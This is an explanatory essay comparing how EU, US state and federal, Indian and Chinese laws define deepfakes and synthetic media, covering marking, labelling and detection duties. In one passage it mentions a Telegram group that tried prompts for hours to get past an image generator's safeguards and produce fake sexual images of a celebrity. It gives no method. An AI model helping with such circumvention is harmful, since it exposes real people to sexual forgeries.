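# How laws define synthetic and altered media, and where the definitions fail

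## What the laws cover and how their definitions are built

Synthetic media is images, audio, video or text that software makes, wholly or in part, in place of a camera, microphone or writer. The best-known kind is the deepfake, a picture or recording that seems to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, traces the word to a Reddit user of that name who in 2017 used it for pornographic images that put real people's faces on other people's bodies. The word combines "deep learning", the kind of machine learning behind such face swaps, and "fake".

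The word "deepfake" has since expanded to include cloned voices and invented speeches, and legislatures on several continents have passed laws about deepfakes. Few of them use the same term. The EU uses "deep fake", California's election law uses "materially deceptive content", a US federal law uses "digital forgery", and India uses "synthetically generated information". These terms aren't quite synonyms, and the differences matter because a law applies only to what its definition covers. A definition can miss a vicious fake or subject a harmless picture to a penalty or labeling requirement.

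### From a 1996 statute to hundreds of bills

Legislators were regulating computer-generated images well before the term "deepfake" existed. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation* (2025) recounts that in 1996 the US Congress passed the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which covered any computer-generated image that "is, or appears to be" of a minor in a sexual act. In 2002 the Supreme Court found provisions of the Act overbroad because they also banned speech that the government had no good reason to forbid. Congress tried again in 2003, replacing "appears to be" with "is indistinguishable from", and "indistinguishable" has since appeared in deepfake laws in the United States and India.

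In 2019, Virginia, Texas and California passed the first state laws aimed at deepfakes, and each prohibited something different. *Seeking to define deepfakes from U.S. state laws* (Meneses, 2024) sets out their wording. Virginia's law covers anyone who creates or modifies an image "with the intent to depict an actual person". The Texas law covers a "deep fake video", a term the other two don't use, made "with the intent to deceive". California's covers an intentionally manipulated recording of a candidate that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be authentic".

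Ballotpedia counts 174 state deepfake laws passed between 2019 and 10 July 2025, 82 percent of them in 2024 and 2025. By July 2025, 45 states had a law on sexual deepfakes and 28 had one on political deepfakes. CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, which analyzes a state legislation tracker as of April 2026, counts more than 400 bills since 2019.

The two counts are inconsistent. CAID finds 42 bills introduced in 2024 in states with calendar-year sessions, while Ballotpedia finds 52 laws already enacted by July of that year. CAID also finds no bills in Indiana or Michigan, yet *States Legislating Against Digital Deception* (Goldberg, 2025) quotes enacted statutes from both. The most likely explanation is that the two teams defined "deepfake law" differently. CAID's count of 400 is best treated as a minimum.

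### Punish, remove, disclose

What a law does with a deepfake once it has defined one explains much of the disagreement over words.

Some laws punish people for sharing deceptive media near elections. Texas made it a crime to create and share a deep fake video within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. California's earlier law covered the 60 days before an election and exempted media that carried a disclosure, according to the digest to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024). AB 2839 went further, barring people from knowingly distributing, with malice, election advertising that contains materially deceptive content. The ban applies for 120 days before the vote and in some cases 60 days after it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 2839* (2024).

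Other laws require removal of the content. A companion California statute required online platforms to identify and remove materially deceptive election content, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *California Enacts New Laws To Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024). Federal court rulings in *Kohls v. Bonta* went against both California laws. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including forged ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

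Other laws allow the content to stay up but require someone to tell viewers that it is synthetic or altered. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the largest of these. Most American election laws combine prohibition with disclosure. Ballotpedia reports that most states with such laws allow a political deepfake if it carries a disclosure, while three states ban it before an election even with one.

A single definition of synthetic and altered media rarely works for every purpose, because the people who apply it have different information. A prosecutor can seize a computer, read the maker's messages and prove which software the maker used and why. A platform moderator with 48 hours to decide has only a file and a complaint. The company that runs an image generator knows how a picture was made but not whom it will fool. A definition that depends on intent therefore suits the prosecutor but is almost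 useless to the moderator and the company.

The harm from an overly wide definition also depends on the type of law. A marking duty can use a wide definition because a hidden mark on a picture that did not need one does little damage. An equally wide definition in a criminal statute would make it a crime to retouch holiday photographs. Rothman suggests that American laws tend to require intent to deceive out of concern that a looser standard would violate the First Amendment, especially where the penalty is criminal.

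A statute can offer a remedy but require proof that plaintiffs cannot get in time. Goldberg gives the example of candidates who sue to stop a deepfake in the last weeks of a campaign. They need a court order at once, before the parties exchange evidence, but in California, Michigan and Utah they must show what the sharer intended, and they do not yet have evidence of that.

### Providers, deployers, marks and labels

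The EU handled the problem by putting two thresholds in one article. Understanding them requires a few terms that also help in reading laws elsewhere.

*Article 3* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's official text, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The company behind an image generator is therefore a provider, and an advertising agency that uses the generator to put a celebrity into a commercial is a deployer. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a client that merely commissions the commercial is neither, nor is a platform that only hosts it. The guidelines are not binding, since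 only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will work from them.

Providers must add a machine-readable mark, a signal in or attached to the content that software can detect but people usually cannot see. It may be a watermark embedded in the pixels or sound, or metadata stored with the file. Deployers must add a visible label, a notice that people can perceive without any tool (for audio, it can be spoken). Neither replaces the other. In the Commission's view, a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark instead of a label, because the mark does not inform a person looking at the screen.

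Provenance data is more complete than either. It is a record, attached to a file, of where the file came from and how people have changed it since. The EU does not require providers to keep the whole history. Utah's election law goes further, according to Goldberg, and requires anyone who publishes a campaign deepfake to embed provenance data in a form that shows tampering.

The EU's marking duty covers much more content than its labelling duty. Article 50(2) requires a mark on AI-made image, audio, video and text, subject to exceptions that include standard editing. Article 50(4) requires a label only on deep fakes and on some text about matters of public interest. The Commission gives the example of an AI-generated image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which the provider of the image generator has to mark but nobody has to label, because it is not a deep fake. The labelling duty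 falls on deployers, and a person who makes a convincing fake for personal amusement is not one, so that fake can carry the provider's mark and no label. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, although Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, notes that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking.

### The five elements

These definitions all use the same few elements: the tool someone used, the alteration they made with it, the medium of the result, the subject it shows, and its effect on a viewer. A list of exclusions often follows. A file must satisfy every element, so adding an element narrows the law, while adding an alternative within an element ("image, audio or video") widens it.

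A case can fall outside a law because it lacks one element of the definition. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in a cloned voice of President Biden. Goldberg observes that the Texas definition could not reach a case like that because it covers only video. The same deception carried out by video would be a crime under that statute.

The table splits four definitions into their elements. Quotation marks in the EU column show the Act's own words. The other three columns paraphrase.

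| | EU AI Act, Art. 3(60): deep fake | California AB 2839: materially deceptive content | US TAKE IT DOWN Act: digital forgery | India, 2026 rules: synthetically generated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law does | Requires a visible label | Bans distribution in election advertising | Punishes publication and requires removal | Requires labels and embedded data |
| Tool | "AI-generated or manipulated" | Any digital means | Software, AI or any other technological means | Any computer resource |
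| Alteration | Generation or manipulation | Creation or modification | Creation, including by altering an authentic picture | Creation, modification or alteration |
| Medium | "image, audio or video content" | Audio or visual media | Intimate visual depictions | Audio, visual or audio-visual information |
| Subject | "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" | Whatever the media depicts; the ban then lists candidates, officials and voting equipment, among others | An identifiable individual | An individual or an event |
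| Effect on a viewer | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | Would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record | A reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic picture | Appears real, and people are likely to find it indistinguishable from a real person or event |
| Exclusions | None in the definition itself | Minor modifications that do not significantly change content or meaning | None in the definition itself | Routine good-faith editing, ordinary documents, accessibility improvements |

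Of the four definitions, only the EU's requires the use of artificial intelligence. A fake made by hand in an ordinary photo editor falls outside Article 3(60) but could fall under the other three. The EU definition also covers the widest range of subjects, including buildings and events such as floods, and the Commission reads "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers fakes made with almost any tool, but only if they are intimate images.

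The table has no row for intent because legislators usually put it in the offence, as a fact about the person who shares the file. Texas is the exception in Goldberg's comparison of criminal laws. Its definition of a "deep fake video" requires intent to deceive, and the crime also requires intent to harm a candidate or sway the vote. A fake made without intent to deceive is therefore not a "deep fake video" in Texas, even if thousands of people believe it.

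### Origin and appearance

A definition can count content as synthetic because of how someone made it (an origin test) or because of how it looks or sounds (an appearance test). Tool and alteration belong to the origin test, and subject and effect belong to the appearance test. Goldberg finds nearly the same split among state election laws, some of which target "fabricated media" and others "material deception", and takes this as a sign that legislators had two harms in mind, one that occurs when somebody makes the fake and another when somebody shares it.

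Meneses borrows a nearly pure origin test from Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, which defines synthetic media as any video, image, text or voice generated "in whole or in part by artificial intelligence algorithms". This covers even a generated drawing of a teapot. Minnesota's 2023 law combines the two tests. The recording must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it, and its making must have depended substantially on technical means "rather than the ability of another individual" to do an impersonation, which excludes a human mimic's unaided performance.

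The EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act describe the content to be labelled in similar words, but only the AI Act limits it to content made or altered with AI. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, lists marking such content among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks. As quoted in Taylor Wessing's *The EU's high stakes bet on taming deepfakes*, it covers "a generated or manipulated image, audio or video", with no mention of AI. A platform may therefore have to mark a photograph that someone doctored by hand, even though the AI Act never required a deployer to label it.

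An appearance test spares the law from naming a tool, and Rothman favours one for roughly that reason. Her working definition covers any image, sound or performance that seems to be a genuine recording of someone but is not, whatever the technology. Someone still has to know that the event in the recording did not happen, because a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe also appears authentic. The difference lies in how the recording was made, which looking at it will not necessarily reveal. The word "falsely" in the EU and California definitions creates the same requirement.

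### What comparisons of state laws have found

Several scholars have laid American definitions side by side, though none has covered anything like all 174 laws.

Meneses examined five state laws, from Texas, Hawaii, Washington, Louisiana and Minnesota. All five cover video, four cover still images, three cover audio, and none mentions text. Only Washington's law names an AI technique, "generative adversarial network techniques" (an older way of making fakes), but it adds "or other digital technology", so the definition isn't limited to that technique. Two of the laws use the word "false" or "falsely", while in the other three the reader has to infer falsity. The sample is skewed because Meneses included only laws that were in force by the end of August 2023 and used the word "deepfake" or "synthetic". This excluded Virginia's law and both of California's 2019 laws, which cover much the same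 conduct in other words.

Meneses concludes from this that a good definition should mention AI, falsity and every medium, because a definition that left out AI would also cover Photoshop and special effects. Rothman thinks the law should not depend on the technology used. Counting the terms used in five statutes cannot settle this, because it depends on whether the law should cover forgeries made by hand.

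The ten laws Goldberg covers all concern campaign advertising, but they use different terms for what they regulate. Texas regulates a "deep fake video", California "materially deceptive audio or visual media", and Washington "synthetic media". Some key words are open to interpretation. Florida's law depends on intent to "injure" a candidate, which could mean harm to a reputation or something much wider. Several states explicitly exempt satire, while others, including Wisconsin, do not.

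*US States Struggle to Define “Deepfakes” and Related Terms* (Williams, 2024) compares state laws on sexual deepfakes of adults, which 21 states had when it was written. Several of those laws mention artificial intelligence, but very few define it. By Williams's analysis, a woman whose profile photograph someone had turned into an explicit still image would probably have had a case in California at the time but not in Texas, where the definition again covered only video.

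Rothman compares definitions more widely, across federal bills, state statutes, agencies and dictionaries, and identifies two crucial differences: whether the fake must be likely to deceive, and whether it must show a person. Her comparison and the others suggest that American drafters differ most sharply over the effect on a viewer. Some leave it out entirely, as in Tennessee's law on digital replicas, which depends on whether the person depicted gave permission.

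### Four hard cases

Clear cases are of little use for judging a definition, because nearly every definition covers a generated video of a president declaring war. Four harder cases each test a different element.

Whether a partial edit counts as manipulation or ordinary photography depends on how much alteration a law tolerates. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a paper on the EU definition, gives the example of Google's Best Take feature, which merges several shots of a group so that everyone has a good expression in the same picture. Every face is real and on the right person, but the moment shown never happened.

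Drawings raise the opposite difficulty. An AI-generated cartoon of a real politician may be entirely synthetic and clearly recognizable as that person, but nobody would mistake it for a recording. Origin tests cover it, but appearance tests mostly do not, even when it is used to spread a damaging lie.

A composite combines parts of different origin in one work, such as a real actor walking through a generated city or genuine footage with a cloned voice. Each part might pass on its own, so the law has to specify whether to judge the parts or the whole. Of the four definitions in the table, only the TAKE IT DOWN Act's does so expressly.

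The last case is a video of unknown origin that reaches a platform or newsroom with no mark, provenance data or known maker. It may be authentic, or someone may have faked it with an AI system, ordinary editing software, or actors and make-up. Under the EU definition, only the AI-made fake is a deep fake.

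## Definitions that turn on the tool: "made with artificial intelligence"

A legislature can limit a law on convincing fakes to those made with artificial intelligence, or it can cover false pictures however they are made, which lawyers call technology-neutral drafting. Many statutes fall between the two, and whether they cover a forgery made without AI can depend on a few words.

### From "AI-generated" to "technical means"

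The EU's definition of a deep fake names AI as the only tool, but its wording is ambiguous. The phrase "AI-generated or manipulated" could be read to include manipulation without AI, such as retouching a photograph by hand. The European Commission's guidelines rule out this reading. They apply the labelling duty only when an AI system is used, and they describe manipulation as an AI system's alteration of existing content. The Act also defines an AI system, roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or content. That definition excludes a crop tool that follows fixed instructions.

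Some American election laws are just as narrow. Paget's survey of rules on political advertising, *(Synthetic) Stump Speech* (2024), finds that Florida's law covers only media made with generative AI. Michigan's covers only media produced by AI, a term the statute defines.

Other laws name AI only as an example. Indiana's law on sexual images covers anything created or modified with a "computer software program, artificial intelligence, application, or other digital editing tools". North Carolina's covers images made or altered "by technological means, including algorithms or artificial intelligence". Leaving AI undefined matters little in a list like Indiana's, because a prosecutor who cannot show that a program counts as AI can still call it software. It would be a problem in a law that covered only AI-made images, since a defendant could argue that the app was not AI.

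Williams suggests two reasons why so few state laws on sexual deepfakes define "artificial intelligence." The term is hard to define, partly because marketers apply it to simple statistical models, and a precise definition may be obsolete within months.

The definitions in California's AB 2839 and India's 2026 rules don't require the use of AI. The California law covers media that is "digitally created or modified", and the Indian rules cover information that someone creates or alters "using a computer resource", so using an ordinary photo editor meets the tool requirement in both.

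Minnesota's election law, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, mentions neither AI nor computers. To count as a deep fake, media must realistically show speech or conduct in which the person did not engage. Its production must also have been "substantially dependent upon technical means", rather than on a human impersonator's skill. The state's law on sexual deepfakes, *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*, uses the same test.

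The Texas election law of 2019 does not require that a video be made with any particular tool. As Langa quotes it in *Deepfakes, Real Consequences* (2021), the law covers any video that seems to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the maker meant to deceive.

### One scene made four ways

In May 2019, a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, spread across social media. Someone had slowed down real footage of a speech so that she seemed to slur her words, as if drunk. *Destined to Deceive*, a law review note on political deepfakes, reports that the video kept her actual words and drew more than 2.5 million views within days. The note calls the video a deepfake, but Paget calls it a shallowfake, the usual name for a fake made by simple editing without machine learning.

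Suppose four people each want voters to believe that a politician was drunk at a lectern. The first generates the scene with an image model. The second edits a real photograph in an ordinary photo editor, pasting a bottle into her hand and redrawing her eyelids. The third slows genuine footage, as in the Pelosi case, and the fourth films a lookalike actor swaying at a lectern. The table shows which of these fakes each law covers, assuming that the fake would fool a reasonable person and that the law's other conditions, such as timing and intent, are met.

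| Law | Image model | Photo editor, by hand | Slowed footage | Lookalike actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No | No | No |
| Florida election law | Yes | No | No | No |
| Washington election law | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| California AB 2839 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| India, 2026 rules | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Minnesota election law | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
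| Texas election law, 2019 | Only as a video | Only as a video | Probably | Yes |

Washington's law names one AI technique, the generative adversarial network, and adds "or other digital technology". In such a network, one neural network produces images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train together until the second no longer can. Mohlin (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, a study of criminal laws on fake sexual images, warns that "other digital technology" may not cover a photo editor, though it looks broad enough to. Delaware's law uses the same phrase, and American courts often interpret a general term by the words around it. Next to "generative adversarial network", "other digital technology" could mean only other kinds of deep learning. That would include the diffusion models behind many image generators, which start from random noise and remove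 it step by step, but exclude the photo editor and the slowed footage. Indiana's list avoids the problem because its examples are already broad.

Minnesota's treatment of slowed footage is harder to predict. Paget cites the law as one that exempts shallowfakes, but nothing in the text expressly does so. Slowing a video plainly depends on technical means and involves no impersonator. Paget's reading makes more sense under the requirement that the person "did not in fact engage" in the speech or conduct, because Pelosi did speak every word in the clip. But she did not slur them, and slurring is arguably conduct, so I would not expect courts to agree easily.

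The state's descriptions of the law differ too. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024) describes deep fakes as the product of "tools powered by artificial intelligence", which would exclude both the hand-edited photograph and the slowed footage. The Minnesota House Research Department (2023) uses the phrase "technical means rather than impersonation", which is closer to the statute. The Secretary of State's guide cannot change the statute, but it tells readers to notify the police about suspicious content, and someone who trusts it might not report a doctored photograph.

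The lookalike is a problem for the California and Indian definitions. A phone is a computer and every video it records is a digital file, so a recording of the actor is, read literally, "digitally created". It would also falsely appear to be an authentic record. A court might reject that reading because it makes "digitally" almost meaningless, but the word does not exclude the actor. Minnesota's drafters addressed lookalikes directly.

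Minnesota's test works less neatly when a human impersonator and software share the job. Langa describes a 2019 art project that showed Mark Zuckerberg boasting about his control of people's data. Its makers trained an algorithm on short clips of his face and matched his mouth to the movements of a voice actor. The picture depends on technical means, and the word "substantially" probably brings the whole video within the test. But if the actor could mimic Zuckerberg's voice unaided, the soundtrack released on its own would fall outside it.

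### The argument for naming AI

Langa and Paget each supply parts of an argument for singling out AI, though neither sets it out in this form:

1. AI lets people without skill or money make convincing fakes quickly.
2. Fakes that are cheap to make will appear in much greater numbers and spread faster than anyone can correct them.
3. A law that restricts speech should go no further than the new problem requires.
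4. The use of AI is a clear trigger, because people generally know whether they used it.

So a law on fakes should apply to those made with AI.

The claim that AI makes fakes easier to produce has become stronger over time. Langa says fake videos were once scarce because editing tools were poor and took expertise and time to use. In 2024, Paget reported that work that once took months took hours or days. Paget also cites a 2023 argument that bad actors had little reason to use costly synthetic media while shallowfakes were available. Image models have since removed much of that cost, but making a shallowfake by slowing a video still takes almost no skill.

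The claim about scale is a weaker reason to exclude other tools. Langa points to cheap, instant distribution and to people's habit of sharing negative or surprising information without checking it. Both help a slowed video spread as much as a generated one. AI may well increase the number of fakes, but a single fake made by hand can still reach millions of people.

Limiting a law to media made with AI is attractive in the United States, where the First Amendment makes broad restrictions on political speech hard to defend. Paget thinks that some states exempted shallowfakes partly to keep their laws narrow. But a law can cover media made with any tool and still be narrow, for example by applying only in the weeks before an election or only to people who know that the material is false.

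A clear trigger is most useful to companies that make or use AI systems. An advertising agency knows whether it used an image generator, and the generator's provider can build a hidden mark into every output. The trigger is much less useful to a platform that receives a file from a stranger and cannot easily prove which tool made it. Facebook nevertheless adopted an AI condition in January 2020. Its rule, as Langa quotes it, removed manipulated videos only if they were the product of AI or machine learning and would mislead viewers into thinking that someone "said words that they did not actually say". The rule did not cover the Pelosi video, which met neither condition.

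The main objection is that the tool makes no difference to the people a fake harms. Langa recounts that in March 2019 the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call in a cloned version of his boss's voice. A skilled mimic could have cost the company just as much. Voters who believed that Pelosi was drunk were equally mistaken whether or not a neural network was used.

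This objection is strong against laws that compensate victims or punish deception, since those laws exist because of the harm. It is weaker against a duty to mark AI output, which depends on a provider who can add the mark. EU law roughly follows this distinction. The Digital Services Act's measure for large platforms covers fakes made with any tool, while the AI Act's marking duty is limited to AI output.

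### Mohlin's case against defining fakes by how people make them

Mohlin develops the objection for fake sexual images. One of her examples is Patrick Carey, who put the faces of former classmates onto pornographic videos and posted them with the women's names, addresses and phone numbers. New York had no law against such images of adults, so prosecutors had to rely on one video of an underage victim. Many states that filled such gaps defined the crime by how the image was made, which Mohlin argues was a mistake.

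She divides these laws into two groups. Technique laws, like those of Delaware and Indiana, specify the process. Delaware's risks being too narrow, as explained above. Indiana's is too broad because it doesn't require the depiction to be realistic. Mohlin's example is a 1984 cartoon of Henry Kissinger, a former US Secretary of State, naked and having sex with a figure whose head is a globe. She argues that the cartoon would fall under Indiana's statute if it were drawn on a computer, although the harm is nothing like that suffered by the women Carey targeted.

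Input laws specify the source material. Iowa and Virginia require the maker to have used the victim's image. New York requires an image of someone else or a computer-generated image, and Vermont accepts any of these. Mohlin concedes that such laws now cover the vast majority of cases, but she thinks they will become outdated. A model could learn general human features and then produce a recognizable likeness from a detailed written description without receiving a picture of the victim, and the Iowa and Virginia laws would not cover that image.

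Her evidence that people would go to this trouble comes from the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024. Members of a Telegram group spent hours trying prompts that would get past the safeguards on Microsoft's image generator. They were persistent, but Swift is one of the most photographed people alive, so the case does not show that anyone could describe a private person well enough for a model to reproduce that person's face. Uploading the person's photograph is simpler, and the laws in Iowa and Virginia already cover that.

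Mohlin does not think that leaving the tool out of a definition is enough either. The original Texas law on sexual deepfakes did not specify a tool, and she tests it on Kanye West's 2016 music video *Famous*, which showed nude wax models of celebrities in bed together. The video appears to fit the statutory definition of a "deep fake video", although nobody used software to create the likenesses. A court might then use the ordinary meaning of "deepfake" to narrow the law. If it takes that word to require deep learning, the law would not cover a fake made in Photoshop, even though the drafters set no limit on the tool. Texas has since amended the definition.

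She would instead define the crime by what the finished image shows. Her definition would cover media that realistically depicts an identifiable person with someone else's nude body, with a computer-generated nude body, or in sexual conduct that did not happen. She bases it on the laws in Florida and Minnesota, and argues that it would still apply even if a future technology turned brain waves into pictures. The depiction would have to be realistic but would not need to pass for genuine, and adding a disclaimer would not be a defense.

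The proposal suits sexual images better than most creation-based definitions do, because the depiction itself causes the harm. It still depends partly on the tool, since one of its three categories requires a body to be "computer-generated". Minnesota's law, which Mohlin uses as a model, also contains the "technical means" test, so a film of a lookalike performer would fall outside it. Her list also does not help with the drunk politician, because a picture of a woman at a lectern is harmless in itself and the damage comes from the false belief it creates.

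### When ordinary tools contain AI

A definition that depends on AI can also become too broad. Many cameras now use machine learning to reduce noise and balance colour, and photo-editing software uses it to select objects, fill gaps and remove blemishes. A law that covered everything "made with AI" would therefore cover a growing share of ordinary photographs.

The four versions of the drunk politician show how this weakens the tool element. The person with the photo editor may use an AI tool to blend the bottle into the picture. The person slowing the footage may use software that generates extra frames to keep the motion smooth, and the lookalike's phone may clean up the recording automatically. All four files would then involve AI, and so would an honest photograph of the real speech taken on the same phone.

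Legislatures have tried to prevent this by adding a threshold. According to Paget, Colorado covers media that someone has substantially created or modified with generative AI. The EU's marking duty exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission's list of exempt edits includes noise reduction, minor colour correction and "minor adjustments to playback speed". Slowing a speech until the speaker sounds drunk is unlikely to qualify, because it changes the meaning. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* warns that the Act's unclear wording could make these exceptions too broad or too limited. These thresholds show that the use of AI is not enough on its own to decide whether a definition should cover a piece of media.

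The lookalike is an awkward case even with a threshold. If his phone uses AI to reduce noise in the recording, the footage has passed through an AI system, resembles a real politician, and falsely appears authentic. Read literally, the EU definition could cover it. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because noise reduction normally has little effect on whether viewers believe what they see. The false impression comes from the actor. If he used an AI filter to make his face look more like the politician's, the footage would become a deep fake.

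## When nobody knows which tool made it

Under the EU definition, whether the lookalike's video is a deep fake depends on whether he used such a filter, which viewers cannot tell from the footage. Every test based on origin has this weakness, because it depends on how the file was made, and the file may contain no trace of that. A platform moderator, judge or voter usually has only a short clip and an account name to go on.

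### How files lose their history

A file can lose its machine-readable mark when people copy it or pass it from one app to another, even if no one means harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) describes watermarking as a technology in its infancy and warns that marks are fairly easy to lose.

Other files never had a mark. The EU's marking duty has applied only since August 2026. California's also began that month and at first covered only generators with more than a million monthly users. An amending law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Pictures generated before these dates are still circulating, and the companies whose tools made them could choose whether to mark them.

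Some people run generative models on their own computers. The European Commission's guidelines apply the marking duty to open-source AI systems, but they exempt anyone who publishes only a component, such as a model, and merely encourage that person to build marking in. A hobbyist who turns the component into a working image generator at home may be the only person left whom the duty could cover, if it covers private use at all, and a regulator would first have to find the hobbyist. The State of California's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) bars sites that host generative models from distributing systems that do not comply, with civil penalties of $5,000 per violation, according to a summary of the law. The ban does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

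Marks can also be wrong. The California committee warns that a genuine photograph or video can end up with an AI system's mark, and that someone might put it there on purpose to cause confusion.

A mark is good evidence that an AI system handled a file, but a missing mark doesn't reliably show that no AI system did. The absence of a mark is weakest as evidence for the files that matter most, those made to deceive, because their makers have a reason to pick a tool that leaves no mark.

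### One clip under four sets of rules

Suppose a clip of the politician swaying at her lectern appears on a large video platform two weeks before an election. It has no mark, and the account that posted it is a day old. The platform's obligations depend on the country.

China has the most elaborate answer. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, use a pure origin test, which covers anything from text to virtual scenes that somebody generated or synthesised with AI. Article 6 then grades the evidence that a platform may have:

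- If the file's metadata contains an "implicit label", the Chinese term for a machine-readable mark, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If the platform finds no such label but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, it must tell viewers that the content might be.
- If it has neither a label nor a declaration but detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must tell viewers that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

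A platform can therefore comply without ever learning the truth, because what it must publish is the state of its evidence.

The ranking is odd for uploaders who admit to using AI. They usually know, and have little reason to lie, yet viewers are told only that the content "might" be AI-generated. The weaker wording makes more sense if "users" includes viewers who report somebody else's post, as the legal blog Inside Privacy seems to read it. But "users" probably means uploaders, since the same article requires platforms to prompt users to declare what they publish.

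If the platform's software finds traces of synthesis in an unmarked clip, viewers see a notice that the clip is suspected to be synthetic. If it finds none, the clip is posted without a notice, as a genuine recording would be. The Chinese central government's text does not define a trace, set an acceptable error rate or give uploaders a procedure for contesting the label. It does forbid people to harm others through improper labelling.

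The platform must also write its finding into the file's metadata, and Inside Privacy lists the possible entries as confirmed, possible or suspected. The next platform to receive the clip will then find another company's guess in the metadata. Article 6 has no clear rule for this case, because the metadata now mentions AI without making clear that AI produced the clip.

Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at China's internet regulator, argued in February 2026 that labelling has turned questions about what AI generated, who generated it and where it came from into workable rules, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. That is plausible for companies that cooperate. Caixin Global (2025) names DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among the firms that introduced measures such as watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.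 When a user asks a service for a copy without a visible label, the rules also require the service to keep logs for at least six months, but an investigator can use those logs only after working out which service to ask.

India amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect on 20 February. According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, platforms with more than five million registered users in India must first require users to declare whether a post is synthetic. They must then use technical measures to verify the declaration, and label the posts they confirm as synthetic.

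Whoever runs the day-old account will presumably declare that the clip is genuine, so the platform has to rely on its own check. India's definition does not require AI, so the platform need not establish which tool somebody used. It still has to establish, from the file alone, that somebody altered the footage.

Hogan Lovells describes the legal standard as "reasonable and proportionate" technical measures. A platform that knowingly allows synthetic content that breaks the rules has failed its due diligence, and Indian law makes due diligence a condition of immunity for what users post. Hogan Lovells mentions no comparable consequence for labelling a genuine video as synthetic. Limiting the rule to platforms that act knowingly reduces their risk, but a cautious company still has reason to set its software to flag too much.

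In November 2026 an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the opposition Congress party, asked the Delhi High Court to review the law that requires platforms to use automated tools to identify and block content. According to Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, the petition alleges that Meta used the name and photographs of Rahul Gandhi, a Congress leader, as keywords for blocking posts. Labelling is a milder measure than blocking, but software that labels posts when in doubt would produce the same kind of grievance.

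California relies on labels instead of making platforms guess where content came from. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a three-part plan: label AI-made content as fake, label much of the genuine content as real, and display both labels online. AB 853 covers the last two parts. From 1 January 2027, a platform with more than two million monthly users must check files for provenance data, tell users whether it found any, and name any AI system or camera identified in the data. It must not knowingly remove the data.

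The legislature has already revised these duties. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces the text that the governor signed on 30 September, which lets platforms ignore marks that do not fit "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. This keeps the task manageable, since no platform could read every company's marks. But a file with a Chinese implicit label could count as unmarked in California if the formats are incompatible.

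For the clip at the lectern, a Californian platform would show that no provenance data is attached. That would be correct but nearly useless, because the platform would show the same statement beside genuine footage from any phone that doesn't add provenance data.

The EU's AI Act imposes no duty on the platform in this case. The European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, and the Digital Services Act may require more of the very largest platforms. The uploader may have no labelling duty either, since the guidelines exempt private users even when they post their deep fakes on social media. To enforce the labelling duty, a regulator would have to identify the maker and show that he used AI and did so professionally. A broadcaster that picked up the clip might have to label it, but under other rules.

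| | What the platform must look for | What viewers of the unmarked clip see | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Embedded label, user's declaration, traces of generation | A notice of suspicion if the platform finds traces, otherwise nothing | 1 September 2025 |
| India | User's declaration, which the platform must verify | A label if the check confirms that the clip is synthetic, otherwise nothing | 20 February 2026 |
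| California | Provenance data in a widely adopted format | An indication that there is none | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Nothing, unless the maker labels it | 2 August 2026 |

### What a detector's flag is worth

The Chinese and Indian rules both fall back on software that analyzes a file's contents. The Indian government has introduced two detection tools of its own, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a news agency report. In April 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that no single solution could yet identify AI content reliably.

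A detector's detection rate is the share of synthetic files it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of genuine files it flags. Before a platform labels somebody's video, it needs to know how many of the flagged files are genuine. That depends on both rates and on the prevalence of synthetic files, meaning their share of all the files the software checks.

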